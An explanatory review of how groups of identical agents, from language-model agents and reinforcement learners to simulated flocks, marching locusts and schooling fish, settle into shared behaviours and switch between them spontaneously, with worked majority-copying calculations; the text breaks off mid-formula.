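# How populations of identical AI agents settle into shared behaviour, and whether they can leave it on their own

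## Identical agents, shared behaviours and what counts as switching

Groups of similar individuals that respond to one another often end up all doing the same thing, even though another behaviour would have worked just as well. Locusts on a ring-shaped track march together, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Traffic keeps to the left in some countries and to the right in others. Copies of one AI model that must agree on an arbitrary name for an object may settle on any of several names. Researchers study how such a group arrives at one behaviour rather than another, and whether it can later switch without any outside change. Much of the mathematics comes from the physics of magnets, in which many atoms align with one another. Biologists, economists and computer scientists have since applied it to animals, social conventions and learning programs.

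A homogeneous population is a group of agents that share the same rule, learning algorithm or model weights. The rule can be a fixed formula, as in a simulated flock where each particle takes the average heading of its neighbours.

A reinforcement learner starts with no knowledge of its task. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It then shifts its strategy (the probability of each action in each state) towards actions that have brought more reward than expected. The learning rate sets how far new experience overrides old, and the discount factor sets how much future reward counts relative to present reward. When several learners share an environment, each one's reward depends on what the others currently do, so each is adapting to conditions that change as the others adapt.

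A language-model agent is built on a large language model, a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next word. A program writes a prompt containing a description of the situation, other agents' messages and sometimes notes from earlier rounds, then turns the model's reply into an action. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, usually stay fixed after training, so whatever the agent learns from its interactions is stored in the prompt. The reply also depends on chance, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next word and the program draws one. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) stresses that language-model agents start with pre-trained knowledge, including expectations about social behaviour, unlike reinforcement learners that start with no prior knowledge. Copies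 of one model therefore share habits before they exchange any messages.

### How identical agents come to differ

Agents that follow the same rule can still act differently at a given moment, partly because their random draws differ. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, gave one small model the same prompt 200 times and counted how often it chose to share a social-media post. When an agent followed three accounts and one of them had shared a post on gun rights, the agent shared that post in 82% of the trials. At that rate, two copies in the same situation would make different choices about 30% of the time.

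Identical agents can also behave quite differently if they have different numbers of contacts in the network. In the same experiment, an agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post passed it on in at most 1% of trials. An agent that saw 20 of its 100 contacts share a post, the same fraction, passed it on in 20 to 94% of trials, depending on the post.

Agents that share a model can also come to behave differently because of their memories. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024), ten agents ran on one model, the now old Llama 2, and started at scattered points on a grid with no personalities or memories. At first, nine of the ten came out as the same type on a Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire. After 100 steps of moving and exchanging messages, the ten fell into five types. The questionnaire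 is a crude measure for a language model, and the tenth agent already answered differently when only its name and coordinates set it apart, so some of the spread may come from small changes in the prompt's wording. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Its fifty agents ran on one model, each with a persona (a text describing a character) and a memory it wrote for itself. Giving an agent another's memory moved its measured behaviour about 60% of the way towards the other agent's, slightly farther than giving it the other agent's persona did.

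### Attractors, basins and metastable states

Suppose people who meet in an office corridor must each step to their own right or left. Let m be the share of people who step right minus the share who step left, so that m is +1 when everyone steps right, −1 when everyone steps left and 0 when the office is evenly split. A number like m that measures how far a group agrees is called an order parameter.

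Both customs are attractors. If nearly everyone steps right and one person steps left by mistake, they bump into someone and go back to stepping right, and m returns to its earlier value. The basin of attraction of "right" is the set of starting mixtures from which the office ends up stepping right. If people have no preference of their own, the basin includes every starting mixture in which a majority steps right.

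If the office has six people and four of them are distracted on the same morning, the custom may well change. A collective state is metastable if it lasts a long time but the group eventually leaves it by chance. In a finite group whose members each behave with some randomness, the corridor customs are metastable attractors. They would last forever only in an infinitely large group. The switching time is the average time the group spends in one attractor before moving to another.

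### Leaving a shared behaviour

A switch is spontaneous if the group moves from one attractor to another while its rules, rewards, membership and environment stay the same. The agents' memories, what they have learned and their positions may all change, because these are part of the group's state. But Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, treat learning rates and discount factors as external parameters, so an engineer who changes one of them partway through has intervened.

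The definition also requires that the group had settled before it changed. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, let groups of 32 language-model agents exchange messages about a question for eight rounds, in 9,600 runs. The share of groups whose initial majority weakened or reversed without intervention reached 11 to 12% with two of the four models. But each agent had formed its first opinion from its persona and the question, before receiving any messages. There is no reason to think the groups were in an attractor when they left that first majority, and most of these cases are probably better described as slow settling than as switching.

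A group can leave a shared behaviour from within by chance, by drift or by cycling. It leaves by chance when enough agents deviate at once, or in quick succession, for the rest to follow them.

In drift, learning or memory slowly alters the agents until the state is no longer stable, though their visible behaviour may hardly change in the meantime. Barfuss and colleagues give an example with two reinforcement learners who can each contribute to a common good or refuse, where each refusal adds ten percentage points to the risk that their environment collapses. From certain starting strategies, the pair seemed to have converged after about 180 steps, stayed there for more than 200 more, and then moved to a very different strategy. The equations contained no randomness and nothing outside had changed. The pair had come close to a saddle, a point that attracts strategies from some directions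 and repels them in others, but had never been in an attractor. An observer who recorded only the behaviour could not have told the two apart, so a long quiet period is weak evidence of stability.

In cycling, the update rules themselves move the group through a repeating sequence of behaviours. Suppose two agents hold opposite opinions and each copies the other. If both update at the same moment, they swap opinions and keep swapping forever; if one updates first, they agree at once. El and colleagues point out that simultaneous updating can produce such oscillations in a system that would otherwise settle. The attractor here is the whole cycle, so the group stays in its attractor even as it leaves each shared behaviour.

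A pushed switch happens when someone intervenes from outside by changing a parameter, replacing members, or inserting a committed minority, meaning agents who hold one choice whatever the others do. A tipping point is the parameter value or minority size at which an attractor disappears. When Barfuss and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor of their two learners, the pair went from refusing to contribute to doing so at about 0.83. When the researchers lowered it again, the pair kept contributing down to 0.7. Between those values, the pair's behaviour depends on its history, an effect called hysteresis.

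### The majority-copying model

The simplest model with all the relevant features has N agents and two options. At each step chance selects one agent, who looks at the average opinion m and picks option one with probability

(1 + tanh(βm)) / 2,

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to +1. The number β, the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority they see. At β = 0 they toss a coin, and at very large β they always join the majority. Physicists know this as the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, and Levin, Luczak and Peres (2007), in *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, analyse the rule in exactly this form. It is of more than historical interest, since De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that most language models they tested follow the same curve.

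Suppose 60% of the group favours option one, so that m = 0.2. With β = 0.8, the next agent picks option one with probability 58%, and the majority shrinks a little. With β = 1.5, the probability is 65%, and the majority grows. The group's later behaviour depends on whether agents understate or exaggerate a small majority in this way.

To see this on a graph, put m on the horizontal axis and draw two lines, the diagonal and the curve tanh(βm), which gives the average choice of the next agent. Levin and colleagues show that the average change of m in one step is close to (tanh(βm) − m)/N, the gap between the two lines divided by the size of the group. Where the curve lies above the diagonal, m rises; where it lies below, m falls. These are points on the curve for two values of β:

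| Average opinion m | tanh(βm) at β = 0.8 | tanh(βm) at β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The slope of the curve at m = 0 is β. If β is below 1, the curve stays below the diagonal to the right of m = 0, so any majority shrinks until the group is evenly split, which is the only stable state. If β is above 1, the curve first rises above the diagonal, then crosses it at a value m* that solves m* = tanh(βm*). At β = 1.5, m* ≈ 0.86, which means 93% of the agents are on one side. By symmetry, the curve also crosses the diagonal at −m*. The states at +m* and −m* are stable, and the even split between them is unstable. The threshold β = 1 does not depend on the number of agents, as *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) also notes, but in a finite group of N agents the transition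 is gradual, over a range of β that *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (2008) puts at the order of 1/√N.

How long does the group stay on one side? Agents change their minds one at a time, so the group has to pass through the even split to reach the other side, and the answer turns on how rarely it gets there. Over a very long run, the probability of finding the group at a given m is proportional to the number of ways of dividing the agents that give this m, times a weight exp(Nβm²/2) for their mutual agreement. The number of ways is roughly exp(N s(m)), where s is the entropy of the split:

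s(m) = −((1+m)/2) ln((1+m)/2) − ((1−m)/2) ln((1−m)/2).

At the even split the entropy has its largest value, ln 2, and the weight for agreement is 1. Dividing the probability at m* by the probability at the even split gives exp(N D), with

D = βm*²/2 + s(m*) − ln 2.

The switching time grows in proportion to this factor. *Transition path sampling algorithm for discrete many-body systems* (Mora, Walczak and Zamponi, 2012) gives the full formula, in which the exponential is multiplied by a prefactor that depends on β but not on N.

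At β = 1.5 the three terms are 0.553, 0.255 and 0.693, so D is about 0.115. The factor exp(N D) is then about 300 for 50 agents and 100,000 for 100 agents, measured in rounds in which each agent updates once on average. For 1,000 agents it is about 10^50, far too long for anyone to observe a switch. The majority force matters as much as group size. For 100 agents, the factor is only about 2 at β = 1.1 but about 10^14 at β = 2. Settling is quick by contrast, since Levin and colleagues prove that the number of rounds a group needs to settle within one side grows only as the logarithm of N.

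These figures are averages, and individual waiting times vary widely around them. Den Hollander and Jovanovski (2019), in *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph*, report that the waiting time has an exponential distribution, both when every agent sees every other and when random links connect the agents. A group that has kept its convention for ten thousand rounds is therefore no more likely to switch in the next round than it was after ten, and about one group in ten will switch within a tenth of the average time.

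The law also holds β fixed as N grows, but it is still unclear whether this is true of language models. De Marzo and colleagues found that the majority force mostly weakens in larger groups, whereas *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that it stays level or rises slightly.

A bias h, a preference for one option regardless of what the others choose, has the same effect as increasing m by h. One of the two states then lasts longer than the other, and den Hollander and Jovanovski call only the shorter-lived one "metastable". By their formula, at β = 1.5 that state exists only up to a bias of about 0.14, which has the same effect as miscounting 7 agents in every 100. Beyond that point, the group switches to the other state without needing a chance fluctuation. If someone raises h past 0.14 and then sets it back to zero, the group stays in its new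 state, so even this small model has a tipping point and hysteresis.

### Independent and shared noise

All of this assumes that each agent's chance deviations are independent of the others'. If 50 agents each err 5% of the time independently, the probability that exactly 25 err at the same time is about 10^-19. If instead all 50 err because of a shared cause that occurs 5% of the time, the probability that they all err together is 5%, and it would be the same for 5,000 agents.

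The majority-copying model with 50 agents switches after hundreds or thousands of rounds because each deviation from the majority makes the next more likely. At β = 1.5, an agent in a settled group goes against the majority in about 7% of its updates. If that rate stayed constant, the probability of half the group being on the wrong side would be about 3 × 10^-16. But each deviation lowers m a little, which raises the rate, so an unlucky run of deviations can keep growing. Independent noise switches the group through this accumulation, which becomes harder as agents are added.

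Shared noise can switch a group at once, without individual errors having to accumulate. A common cause that occurs only once in a million rounds is still thirteen orders of magnitude more likely than 50 agents making independent errors at the same time. So if a large homogeneous group switches often, either its majority force is close to 1, its agents' errors are not independent, or something outside is pushing it. Copies of one language model may well share errors, because a message that misleads one of them is likely to mislead the others too. Ferrarotti and colleagues list failures due to homogeneity among the risks of connecting such agents.

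A workable test is to count a shared cause as internal if it would not have happened without the group. A gust of wind over a flock, a news item in every agent's prompt, or a provider's update to the model would have happened anyway, so a switch that follows is pushed, even if nobody intended it. An odd message that one agent wrote and all the others misread in the same way would not have happened without the group, and neither would the collapse that the two learners cause by refusing to contribute. Switches that begin in these ways are spontaneous, although the exponential law does not describe them. The agents' tendency to misread the message was part of their shared rule before the message was written.

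## Simulated flocks: the Vicsek model and its relatives

Every agent in the majority-copying model responds to the average of the whole group. A bird in a flock responds mainly to the birds around it, and its neighbours change as it flies. Simulated flocks add space and motion to majority-copying, which gives a group new ways to leave a shared behaviour.

Craig Reynolds, a computer-graphics researcher, wrote the best-known early flocking simulation in 1987 to animate birds without scripting each one's path. His "boids" followed three rules: steer away from neighbours that are too close, match the speed and heading of nearby boids, and steer towards the centre of the nearby group. No boid led the others, yet they moved like a flock. Physicists who wanted to know when a common heading appears needed a simpler model.

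### The Vicsek model

In 1995, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, kept only the matching of headings. Their flock consists of N points in a square of side L whose opposite edges join up, so a particle that leaves on the right comes back in on the left. All particles move at the same constant speed v. At each time step they all update their headings θ at once:

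θ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ + Δθ.

The first term is the average heading of all particles within a distance of 1, including the particle itself. It is calculated from the average sine and cosine of the headings, so that 350° and 10° average to 0° rather than 180°. The second term is noise, a random angle between −η/2 and +η/2, drawn independently for each particle at each step.

The order parameter is the length of the flock's average velocity divided by the speed:

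v_a = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (Nv).

v_a is 1 when all headings agree and close to 0 when they are random. Unlike m in the majority-copying model, it does not show which option the group has chosen. A flock can reverse direction while v_a stays near 1, so detecting a change of heading also requires tracking the direction of the average velocity.

Vicsek and colleagues started their particles at random positions with random headings and moved them 0.03 units per step. With 300 particles in a square of side 5 and random turns of at most 3° either way (η = 0.1), all the particles came to share one heading. With the same random turns in a square of side 25, they formed separate groups that moved in different directions. In a square of side 7 with random turns of up to 57° (η = 2), the particles moved almost at random.

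Density matters because alignment has to spread. *The Physics of the Vicsek Model*, a 2015 review, offers the rule of thumb that order sets in roughly where the distance between particles equals the distance a particle travels before noise scrambles its heading. Crowding shortens the first distance and noise shortens the second. In the 1995 simulations, at a density of 0.4 particles per unit area, where a particle often has no neighbour, the threshold for order in a very large flock was still random turns of up to 83° either way. Motion makes this order possible because each particle carries its heading to new neighbours. If the particles stood still, the model would be a kind of two-dimensional magnet that cannot keep a common direction over long distances.

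### Whether order appears gradually or abruptly

Vicsek and colleagues also measured v_a in flocks of 40 to 10,000 particles as they lowered the noise. Below a critical noise η_c, v_a rose smoothly from near zero, roughly as (η_c − η)^0.45. They concluded that order appears gradually, so a flock just below η_c has only a weak common heading.

Nine years later, Grégoire and Chaté, in *Onset of collective and cohesive motion*, simulated faster particles in squares of side up to 1,024 and found that order appeared abruptly. Near the threshold, the flock was usually either clearly ordered or clearly disordered, and the transition showed hysteresis. The ordered particles had gathered into dense bands that travelled through a thin, disordered background. Bands form because particles in a crowd have more neighbours to average over and so align better. Aligned particles then travel together and sweep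 up others, which makes the crowd denser. Grégoire and Chaté attributed the smooth curves of 1995 to flocks that were too small.

They also tried adding the noise at a different point in the rule. In the original model, a particle calculates its neighbours' average heading correctly but follows it with some error. In their variant, the error enters the calculation of the average, so noise has little effect where neighbours agree and a large effect where they do not. This makes the jump visible with only about 2,000 particles, whereas the original noise still gives a smooth curve at that size.

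*Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion* (2007), a fuller study supporting the jump, again attributed the gradual onset to small system sizes. In *On the Emergence of Collective Order in Swarming Systems* (2009), Aldana, Larralde and Vázquez accepted the jump for the variant but disputed it for the original noise. With slow particles, their curves stayed smooth up to 131,044 particles, and they suggested that the joined edges of the simulated square produce the apparent jump.

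Most later work agrees with Grégoire and Chaté. *Self-Propelled Collective Motion with Multiplicative Scalar Noise* (2024) treats the abrupt onset in infinitely large flocks as known. *Small Obstacle in a Large Polar Flock* (Codina, Mahault and colleagues, 2021), which uses the misjudging kind of noise, describes disorder above a noise of about 0.65, travelling bands between about 0.65 and 0.56, and an evenly spread flock below that. But *Criticality and the Onset of Ordering in the Standard Vicsek Model* (2012) still described the onset with the original noise as gradual, and *Mechanism of the Nonequilibrium Phase Transition in Self-Propelled Particles with Alignment* (Yan, 2024) calls the nature of the transition a remaining challenge. The dispute hardly matters for small, slow flocks, where both sides see a smooth curve.

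If the onset is abrupt, order and disorder are both metastable near the threshold, and a finite flock can switch back and forth between them by chance, as the 2015 review describes. In Grégoire and Chaté's simulation of about 33,000 particles in a square of side 512, the flock's state took on the order of 100,000 steps to become uncorrelated with its earlier state.

### Turning without a barrier

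In the Vicsek model, no heading is preferred over any other. If the whole flock happens to turn five degrees to the left, nothing turns it back, because each particle aligns only with its neighbours and they have turned too. The attractor is therefore the full circle of headings rather than any single heading, and the flock wanders along it.

Fava (2026), in *Boundary and bulk perturbations in vectorial active matter*, calculates how fast the flock's mean heading wanders when the particles are well aligned and all have about the same number of neighbours. At each step, the mean heading changes by the average of N independent random angles. If each angle has variance Γ, their average has variance Γ/N, so after t steps the accumulated turn has variance Γt/N.

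If the random angles reach 29° (half a radian) either way, Γ is about 0.083. The typical turn then reaches 180° after about 12,000 steps in a flock of 100 particles, and after ten times as long, about 120,000 steps, in a flock of 1,000. In the majority-copying model at β = 1.5, the same tenfold increase in size multiplied the switching time by about 10^45.

A slight external bias towards one direction, such as the chemical gradient that migrating cells often follow, ends this free drift. In Fava's equations, the mean heading then fluctuates around the favoured direction as if a spring held it there, and the variance of the turn stops growing.

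Particles that can move only left or right cannot turn gradually. For the flock to reverse, particles somewhere in it have to go against a majority that pulls them back, which creates a barrier like the one between the two corridor customs. If every particle interacted with every other, the exponential law would apply and a large flock would practically never reverse.

### How a droplet overturns a flock

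*Metastability of Discrete-Symmetry Flocks* (Benvegnen, Granek and colleagues, 2023) studies a two-direction flock of this kind, the active Ising model. Its particles move on a grid, and any number can share a site. Each particle hops in its own direction at rate v and to each neighbouring site at rate D. It also reverses direction, rarely if most particles on its site share its heading and often if they don't. Without the hopping, every site would be a separate majority-copying group with majority force β. At β = 2, about 98% of the particles on a settled site have the same heading.

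A reversal starts in one place. Suppose the flock is moving right, and by chance several particles on a few adjacent sites switch to moving left within a short time. Where they outnumber the right-movers, the right-movers align with them, and a small droplet of left-movers forms. Most such droplets vanish because right-movers keep arriving from the surrounding flock and turn the left-movers back.

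A droplet above a certain size survives. The researchers inserted droplets of different radii and found that the probability of overturning the flock rose sharply from almost 0 to almost 1 around a critical radius. As they made the flock larger, its size soon stopped affecting this probability.

The surviving droplet grows because it and the flock are moving towards each other. Right-movers that reach its front are outnumbered there, so they turn round and join it. Each one that joins extends the front, which therefore advances faster than the particles travel. Particles also pile up behind the front. If it moves at one and a half times their average speed, for example, the droplet must be five times as dense as the flock, because the number of particles is conserved.

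The rear of the droplet moves more slowly than the front, so the droplet lengthens. It also widens at a steady rate. The droplet trails a nearly empty, disordered region, which the left-movers have moved out of and the right-movers can no longer reach. In a finite square, the droplet can keep growing until the whole flock moves left.

In an ordinary magnet, the tension along a small droplet's edge makes it shrink. Benvegnen and colleagues recover this behaviour as the self-propulsion speed v approaches zero, because the critical radius, above which a droplet grows, then increases without limit. The critical radius also grows roughly in proportion to D, the rate of random hopping, since hopping disperses the droplet. Stronger alignment made the critical radius slightly smaller, so a more orderly flock was no harder to overturn.

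The waiting time for a reversal fell as 1/L², where L is the side of the square. A droplet can start anywhere, and doubling the side gives it four times as many places to do so, so the first one appears in a quarter of the time. At constant density, doubling the number of particles therefore halves the time a flock keeps its heading, whereas under the exponential law doubling the number would roughly square that time.

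The exponential law still holds, but the number in its exponent is now the number of particles needed to start a droplet. *Flocking Regimes in a Simple Lattice Model* gives a formula for a similar flock, in which the chance that a reversal begins in a given step is proportional to the length of the system multiplied by a probability raised to a power that grows with the interaction range and the density. This chance falls exponentially as density increases but rises only linearly with length, so the density need grow only as the logarithm of the length to keep a longer flock stable.

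A large homogeneous group whose members err independently can therefore switch often, even when their majority force is well above 1, if each member sees only its neighbours and a local deviation can spread. A very small flock is too small to contain a droplet of critical size, so it should still follow the exponential law. The flock that keeps its heading longest is then probably of intermediate size, but the simulations do not test this inference directly.

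The evidence for spontaneous reversals comes from flocks with little random hopping, such as D = 0.1 with v = 1. In other flocks, Benvegnen and colleagues inserted the droplets and inferred that they would eventually form by chance. The wait could be very long, since Woo and Noh (2024) report in *Motility-Induced Pinning in Flocking System with Discrete Symmetry* that it grows exponentially with D.

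Woo and Noh also tracked a flock of about 134 million particles after the first droplet appeared. New droplets formed inside the old ones and broke them up, until the flock was a patchwork of left-moving and right-moving regions. The typical size of a region did not depend on the size of the flock, so a very large flock of this kind ends up with no common heading to reverse.

With still stronger alignment, opposing regions block each other. A particle that crosses the boundary immediately turns around and crosses back, again and again, and the boundary stays where it is. Woo and Noh found that these standing boundaries grew until they spanned the grid when D was small compared with v. They could not determine what happens when D is large.

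### Droplets in flocks that can take any heading

Vicsek flocks can also reverse suddenly, but only at some of the noise levels at which they are ordered. Codina and colleagues placed dense blobs of opposing particles in flocks of about two million particles. A large enough blob reversed the flock at a noise of 0.5, but below about 0.40 no blob did, however dense it was.

*How Continuous Symmetry Stabilizes the Ordered Phase of Polar Flocks* (Granek, Chaté and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference. In a two-direction flock, the average heading has to pass through zero at the boundary between opposing streams. Particles that can take any heading can turn sideways there instead. This sideways movement grows and breaks up the front of the droplet, unless the front moves on before the movement becomes large. The movement grows faster at lower noise. In the paper's simulations, an inserted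 droplet grew at a temperature (the model's noise level) of 0.34, while one with three times the radius dissolved at 0.31.

Being free to drift to a new heading thus also protects a flock from sudden reversal when noise is low. Benvegnen and colleagues expect a flock to lose this protection if its surroundings favour a few directions even slightly, because it then behaves like one that can move only in those directions.

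Inserting a blob counts as a push, but a permanent obstacle is harder to classify. When Codina and colleagues put a disc 22 units wide into a square of side 1,024, opposing particles occasionally gathered behind it, formed a dense band and reversed the flock. Because the disc never changed and the reversals came at irregular times, they are spontaneous under the definition used here, although they might never have occurred in an empty square. It is still not known whether a Vicsek flock without obstacles produces such blobs by itself.

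A flock can also lose its heading without finding another. Besse, Chaté and Solon (2022), in *Metastability of Constant-Density Flocks*, simulated equations for a flock whose density stays the same everywhere, an idealisation of particles that die and reproduce quickly. The flock can take any heading, but no dense droplet can form because the density is constant. Instead, an aster forms by chance. This is a point around which the headings are arranged like the spokes of a wheel, and beside it is a curved line across which the headings change abruptly. More asters form along such lines until they fill the space. New asters keep replacing old ones, and the flock as a whole stays disordered.

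The flock kept its common heading for an exponentially distributed time, with a mean that fell roughly as 1/L², as in the two-direction flock. Besse and colleagues found no parameter value beyond which the heading became stable. But when alignment was strong, the heading lasted too long for them to simulate its breakdown, so their claim that it is always metastable is an extrapolation.

### When particles differ

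Fava's calculation also suggests that, when some particles are noisier than others, the variance of the mean heading's random steps depends on the average variance of the individual errors. If a tenth of the particles err by up to 57° either way and the rest by up to 6°, the noisy tenth accounts for more than nine-tenths of the flock's drift, provided the flock stays well aligned. A few erratic particles can therefore largely determine how fast the flock's heading drifts, but they don't turn it in any particular direction.

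Fava reviews simulations in which a few "dissenter" particles ignored their neighbours' headings while the neighbours still took theirs into account. All the particles moved at the same speed, had the same noise and repelled one another on contact. A few percent of dissenters destroyed the common heading, far fewer than the number of fixed obstacles needed to do the same. Changing the noise of all the particles together hardly altered the fraction required. Unlike a committed minority, dissenters have no preferred heading. Each one wanders at random, so they break up the flock's shared direction without steering it towards another.

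## Locusts and fish: spontaneous switches measured in animals

Experimenters studying animals, unlike programmers of simulated flocks, don't know everything that acts on the group, so they have to show that nothing outside it caused a switch. They also need recordings long enough to contain many switches. The best evidence comes from marching locusts, which switch between two directions, and schooling fish, which switch between several formations.

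### Locusts marching in a ring

Young desert locusts, called nymphs, are flightless and march in bands. In *From disorder to order in marching locusts*, Buhl, Sumpter and colleagues (2006) tested whether the animals suddenly align once they are crowded enough, as the Vicsek model predicts. They used a ring-shaped arena, 80 centimetres wide according to BioEd Online's *when locusts swarm en masse*. In a ring, the locusts never reach an end where they must turn back, and the group can march only clockwise or anticlockwise.

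*LOCUST MARCHING ORDERS*, a summary of the experiment, describes how the team filmed groups of 5 to 120 locusts for eight hours and tracked them with software. When only 2 to 7 locusts were moving, they rarely aligned. When 10 to 25 were moving, they marched together most of the time but sometimes suddenly reversed direction. *Synchronising the Swarm* (2006) reports these reversals at densities of 25 to 74 locusts per square metre and almost none at higher densities.

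Yates, Erban and colleagues analysed the same recordings in *Inherent noise can facilitate coherence in collective swarm motion* (2009) to measure how the time between reversals depends on group size. In the less crowded groups, the locusts marched one way for up to two or three hours, then turned round within a few minutes and marched the other way for hours. The researchers discarded the first two hours of each recording, when the locusts' activity was still changing, and pooled several experiments for each group size. Groups of more than 40 reversed too rarely in the remaining six hours to give a useful estimate.

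Yates and colleagues estimated the switching time for the smaller groups in two ways. They counted reversals, and they calculated the switching time from small changes in the group's average velocity U, which is positive for one direction and negative for the other. For each value of U, they measured its average change over the next short interval (the drift) and how much that change varied (the diffusion). In groups of 30, the drift pulled U towards a common march in one direction or the other, as it would with two attractors. The two estimates differed, but both grew roughly exponentially with the number of locusts.

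The mean switching time also grows exponentially with group size in the majority-copying model. In a simplified simulation by Yates and colleagues, where every locust responds to the average of the whole group, the switching time has an explicit formula. At the settings they plotted, each extra locust nearly doubles the switching time. The growth also looked exponential when simulated locusts responded only to others nearby.

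This seems to conflict with the two-direction flock of Benvegnen and colleagues, which reversed sooner when it was larger. But they enlarged the flock's space along with its numbers, which gave a droplet more places to start. The locusts' arena stayed the same size, so adding locusts also increased the crowding. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the longer switching time comes from numbers and how much from density.

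### More randomness when the group is divided

The diffusion varied with U. In groups of 30, it was largest when the locusts were evenly split between the two directions and smallest when they marched in the same direction. Yates and colleagues concluded that individual locusts move more randomly when the group loses its alignment.

To test this idea, the researchers changed the noise in their simulation. A locust now received random kicks 1.5 times as large as before when its neighbours' velocities cancelled out, and about 0.83 times as large when its neighbours all marched one way at the normal speed. The revised simulation reproduced the peak in diffusion and the uneven course of real reversals, and its groups kept their direction longer at every size. In their explanation, the extra randomness soon brings a divided group back to a common direction. They suggest this may benefit locusts,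 because marching locusts bite one another and more of them are exposed from behind in a disordered group.

The evidence for a change in individual behaviour is weaker than the evidence for exponential growth, because the researchers inferred it from the group's average. In the majority-copying model at β = 1.5, the variance of each step in the average opinion is nearly four times as large at an even split as in a settled group. No agent changes its rule, but an agent picked at random from a divided group is more likely to change sides. The original locust simulation gave every animal kicks of the same size in all conditions, so it could not produce a peak in this way. Dyson, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Onset of collective motion in locusts is captured by a minimal model*, attribute the effects of density to demographic noise, the randomness that comes from a limited number of members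 acting at random times.

Locusts often stop, and in *Consensus Formation and Change are Enhanced by Neutrality*, Sontag, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) found from tracks of individual locusts that more of them stand still during a reversal. In their model, a marching locust that meets an oncoming one may stop, then later set off in either direction. These meetings are frequent when the group is divided, so fewer locusts keep marching, and the balance between the two directions fluctuates more when there are fewer marchers. The model switches direction orders of magnitude faster than a version in which the share of stopped locusts stays constant. Its noise is also strongest at an even split, so stopping could account for at least part of the peak that Yates and colleagues measured.

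### Golden shiners between three formations

For *Collective States, Multistability and Transitional Behavior in Schooling Fish* (2013), Tunstrøm, Katz and colleagues filmed groups of 30 to 300 golden shiners, fish about 5 centimetres long. The fish swam for 56 minutes in a 2.1 by 1.2 metre tank, in water 5 centimetres deep. The researchers ran the experiment seven times with each of the smaller group sizes and three times with 300 fish.

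The schools moved among three formations. When polarised, the fish swam in the same direction; when milling, they circled a common centre; and when swarming, they stayed together without any order. Two order parameters distinguish these states. Polarisation is the length of the average heading, as in the Vicsek model, and rotation measures how far the fish circle the same way. A school counted as polarised if its polarisation was above 0.65 and its rotation below 0.35, as milling if its rotation was above 0.65 and its polarisation below 0.35, and as swarming if both were below 0.35. All other combinations formed a transition zone.

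A switch counted only if the school left one state and reached another. Of 4,119 visits to the transition zone lasting more than a second, 47% ended in a new state, and in the rest the school returned to the state it had left.

| Fish | Time polarised | Time milling | Switches per minute | Longest spell of milling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57% | 3% | 2.0 | 17 seconds |
| 70 | 26% | 18% | 1.4 | 110 seconds |
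| 150 | 18% | 36% | 1.2 | 708 seconds |
| 300 | 5% | 45% | 0.8 | 1,245 seconds |

Swarming took up about a tenth of the time at every group size, and the transition zone took up the rest. *Dynamical order and many-body correlations in zebrafish* reports that even groups of three fish switched among the same formations.

On average, groups with ten times as many shiners switched only two and a half times less often. This is a much weaker effect than in the locusts, whose switching times grew exponentially with group size. Milling lasted much longer in larger groups of shiners, but Tunstrøm and colleagues found no significant effect of group size on how long polarised spells lasted.

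The tank wall probably explains much of this. A polarised school travels, so it reaches a wall however many fish it has. At three body lengths a second, it would cross the full length of the tank in about 14 seconds. At the wall, the leading fish slow down and lose their alignment, and the school often becomes a swarm.

A mill stays in one place, so it can avoid the wall for longer. But larger groups also fill more of the tank, and crowding might have forced them to circle. To check this, the researchers put 30 fish in a tank with about a tenth of the area, matching the average density of 300 fish in the large one. These fish did not mill more; they spent less time polarised and switched to swarming more often. In a simulation without walls, groups also shifted from polarised swimming to milling as they grew. Group size therefore seems to stabilise milling by itself. The locust experiment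 could not establish this for marching.

Some switches began inside the school. In one filmed example, a few fish at the front of a polarised school turned, and the others followed them into a sharp curve. Once the leaders could see the back of the school, they followed it, and the school closed into a ring, or mill. A mill can also unravel when fish at its edge turn away.

Swarming fish swam more slowly than polarised or milling fish, so individuals change speed when the group switches into or out of a swarm. The data do not show whether slowing down causes the disorder or the disorder slows the fish. However, speed, density and the alignment of near neighbours hardly changed when the group switched between polarised swimming and milling. These switches are therefore the best evidence in the experiment that the same individual behaviour can sustain two different collective states.

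### Switching in simulated schools

Simulations can test whether a school would alternate this way with no walls. In *Swarming, Schooling, Milling*, Calovi, Lopez and colleagues (2013) used a model based on the tracks of up to 30 barred flagtails, another schooling fish. Each simulated fish turns to align with its immediate neighbours and to approach them, with some randomness. The researchers placed 100 simulated fish in unlimited space and varied the strengths of alignment and attraction.

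When the simulated fish responded equally to neighbours ahead and behind, no significant milling appeared. When they responded more to those ahead, weaker alignment produced milling and stronger alignment produced schooling (polarised swimming). At intermediate alignment, the school switched between milling and schooling while every parameter stayed fixed. Milling required at least about 60 fish at the attraction strength tested, but it did not occur in very large schools because information took too long to cross them. If real schools behave the same way, the shiners' preference for milling would not keep growing with school size.

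Calovi, Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *Collective response to perturbations in a data-driven fish school model*, asked how easily a few unusual fish can change such a school. They added one to nine fish with different strengths of alignment and attraction, and the school responded most near the band where it already alternated. They also measured the undisturbed school's susceptibility,

χ = N(⟨P²⟩ − ⟨P⟩²),

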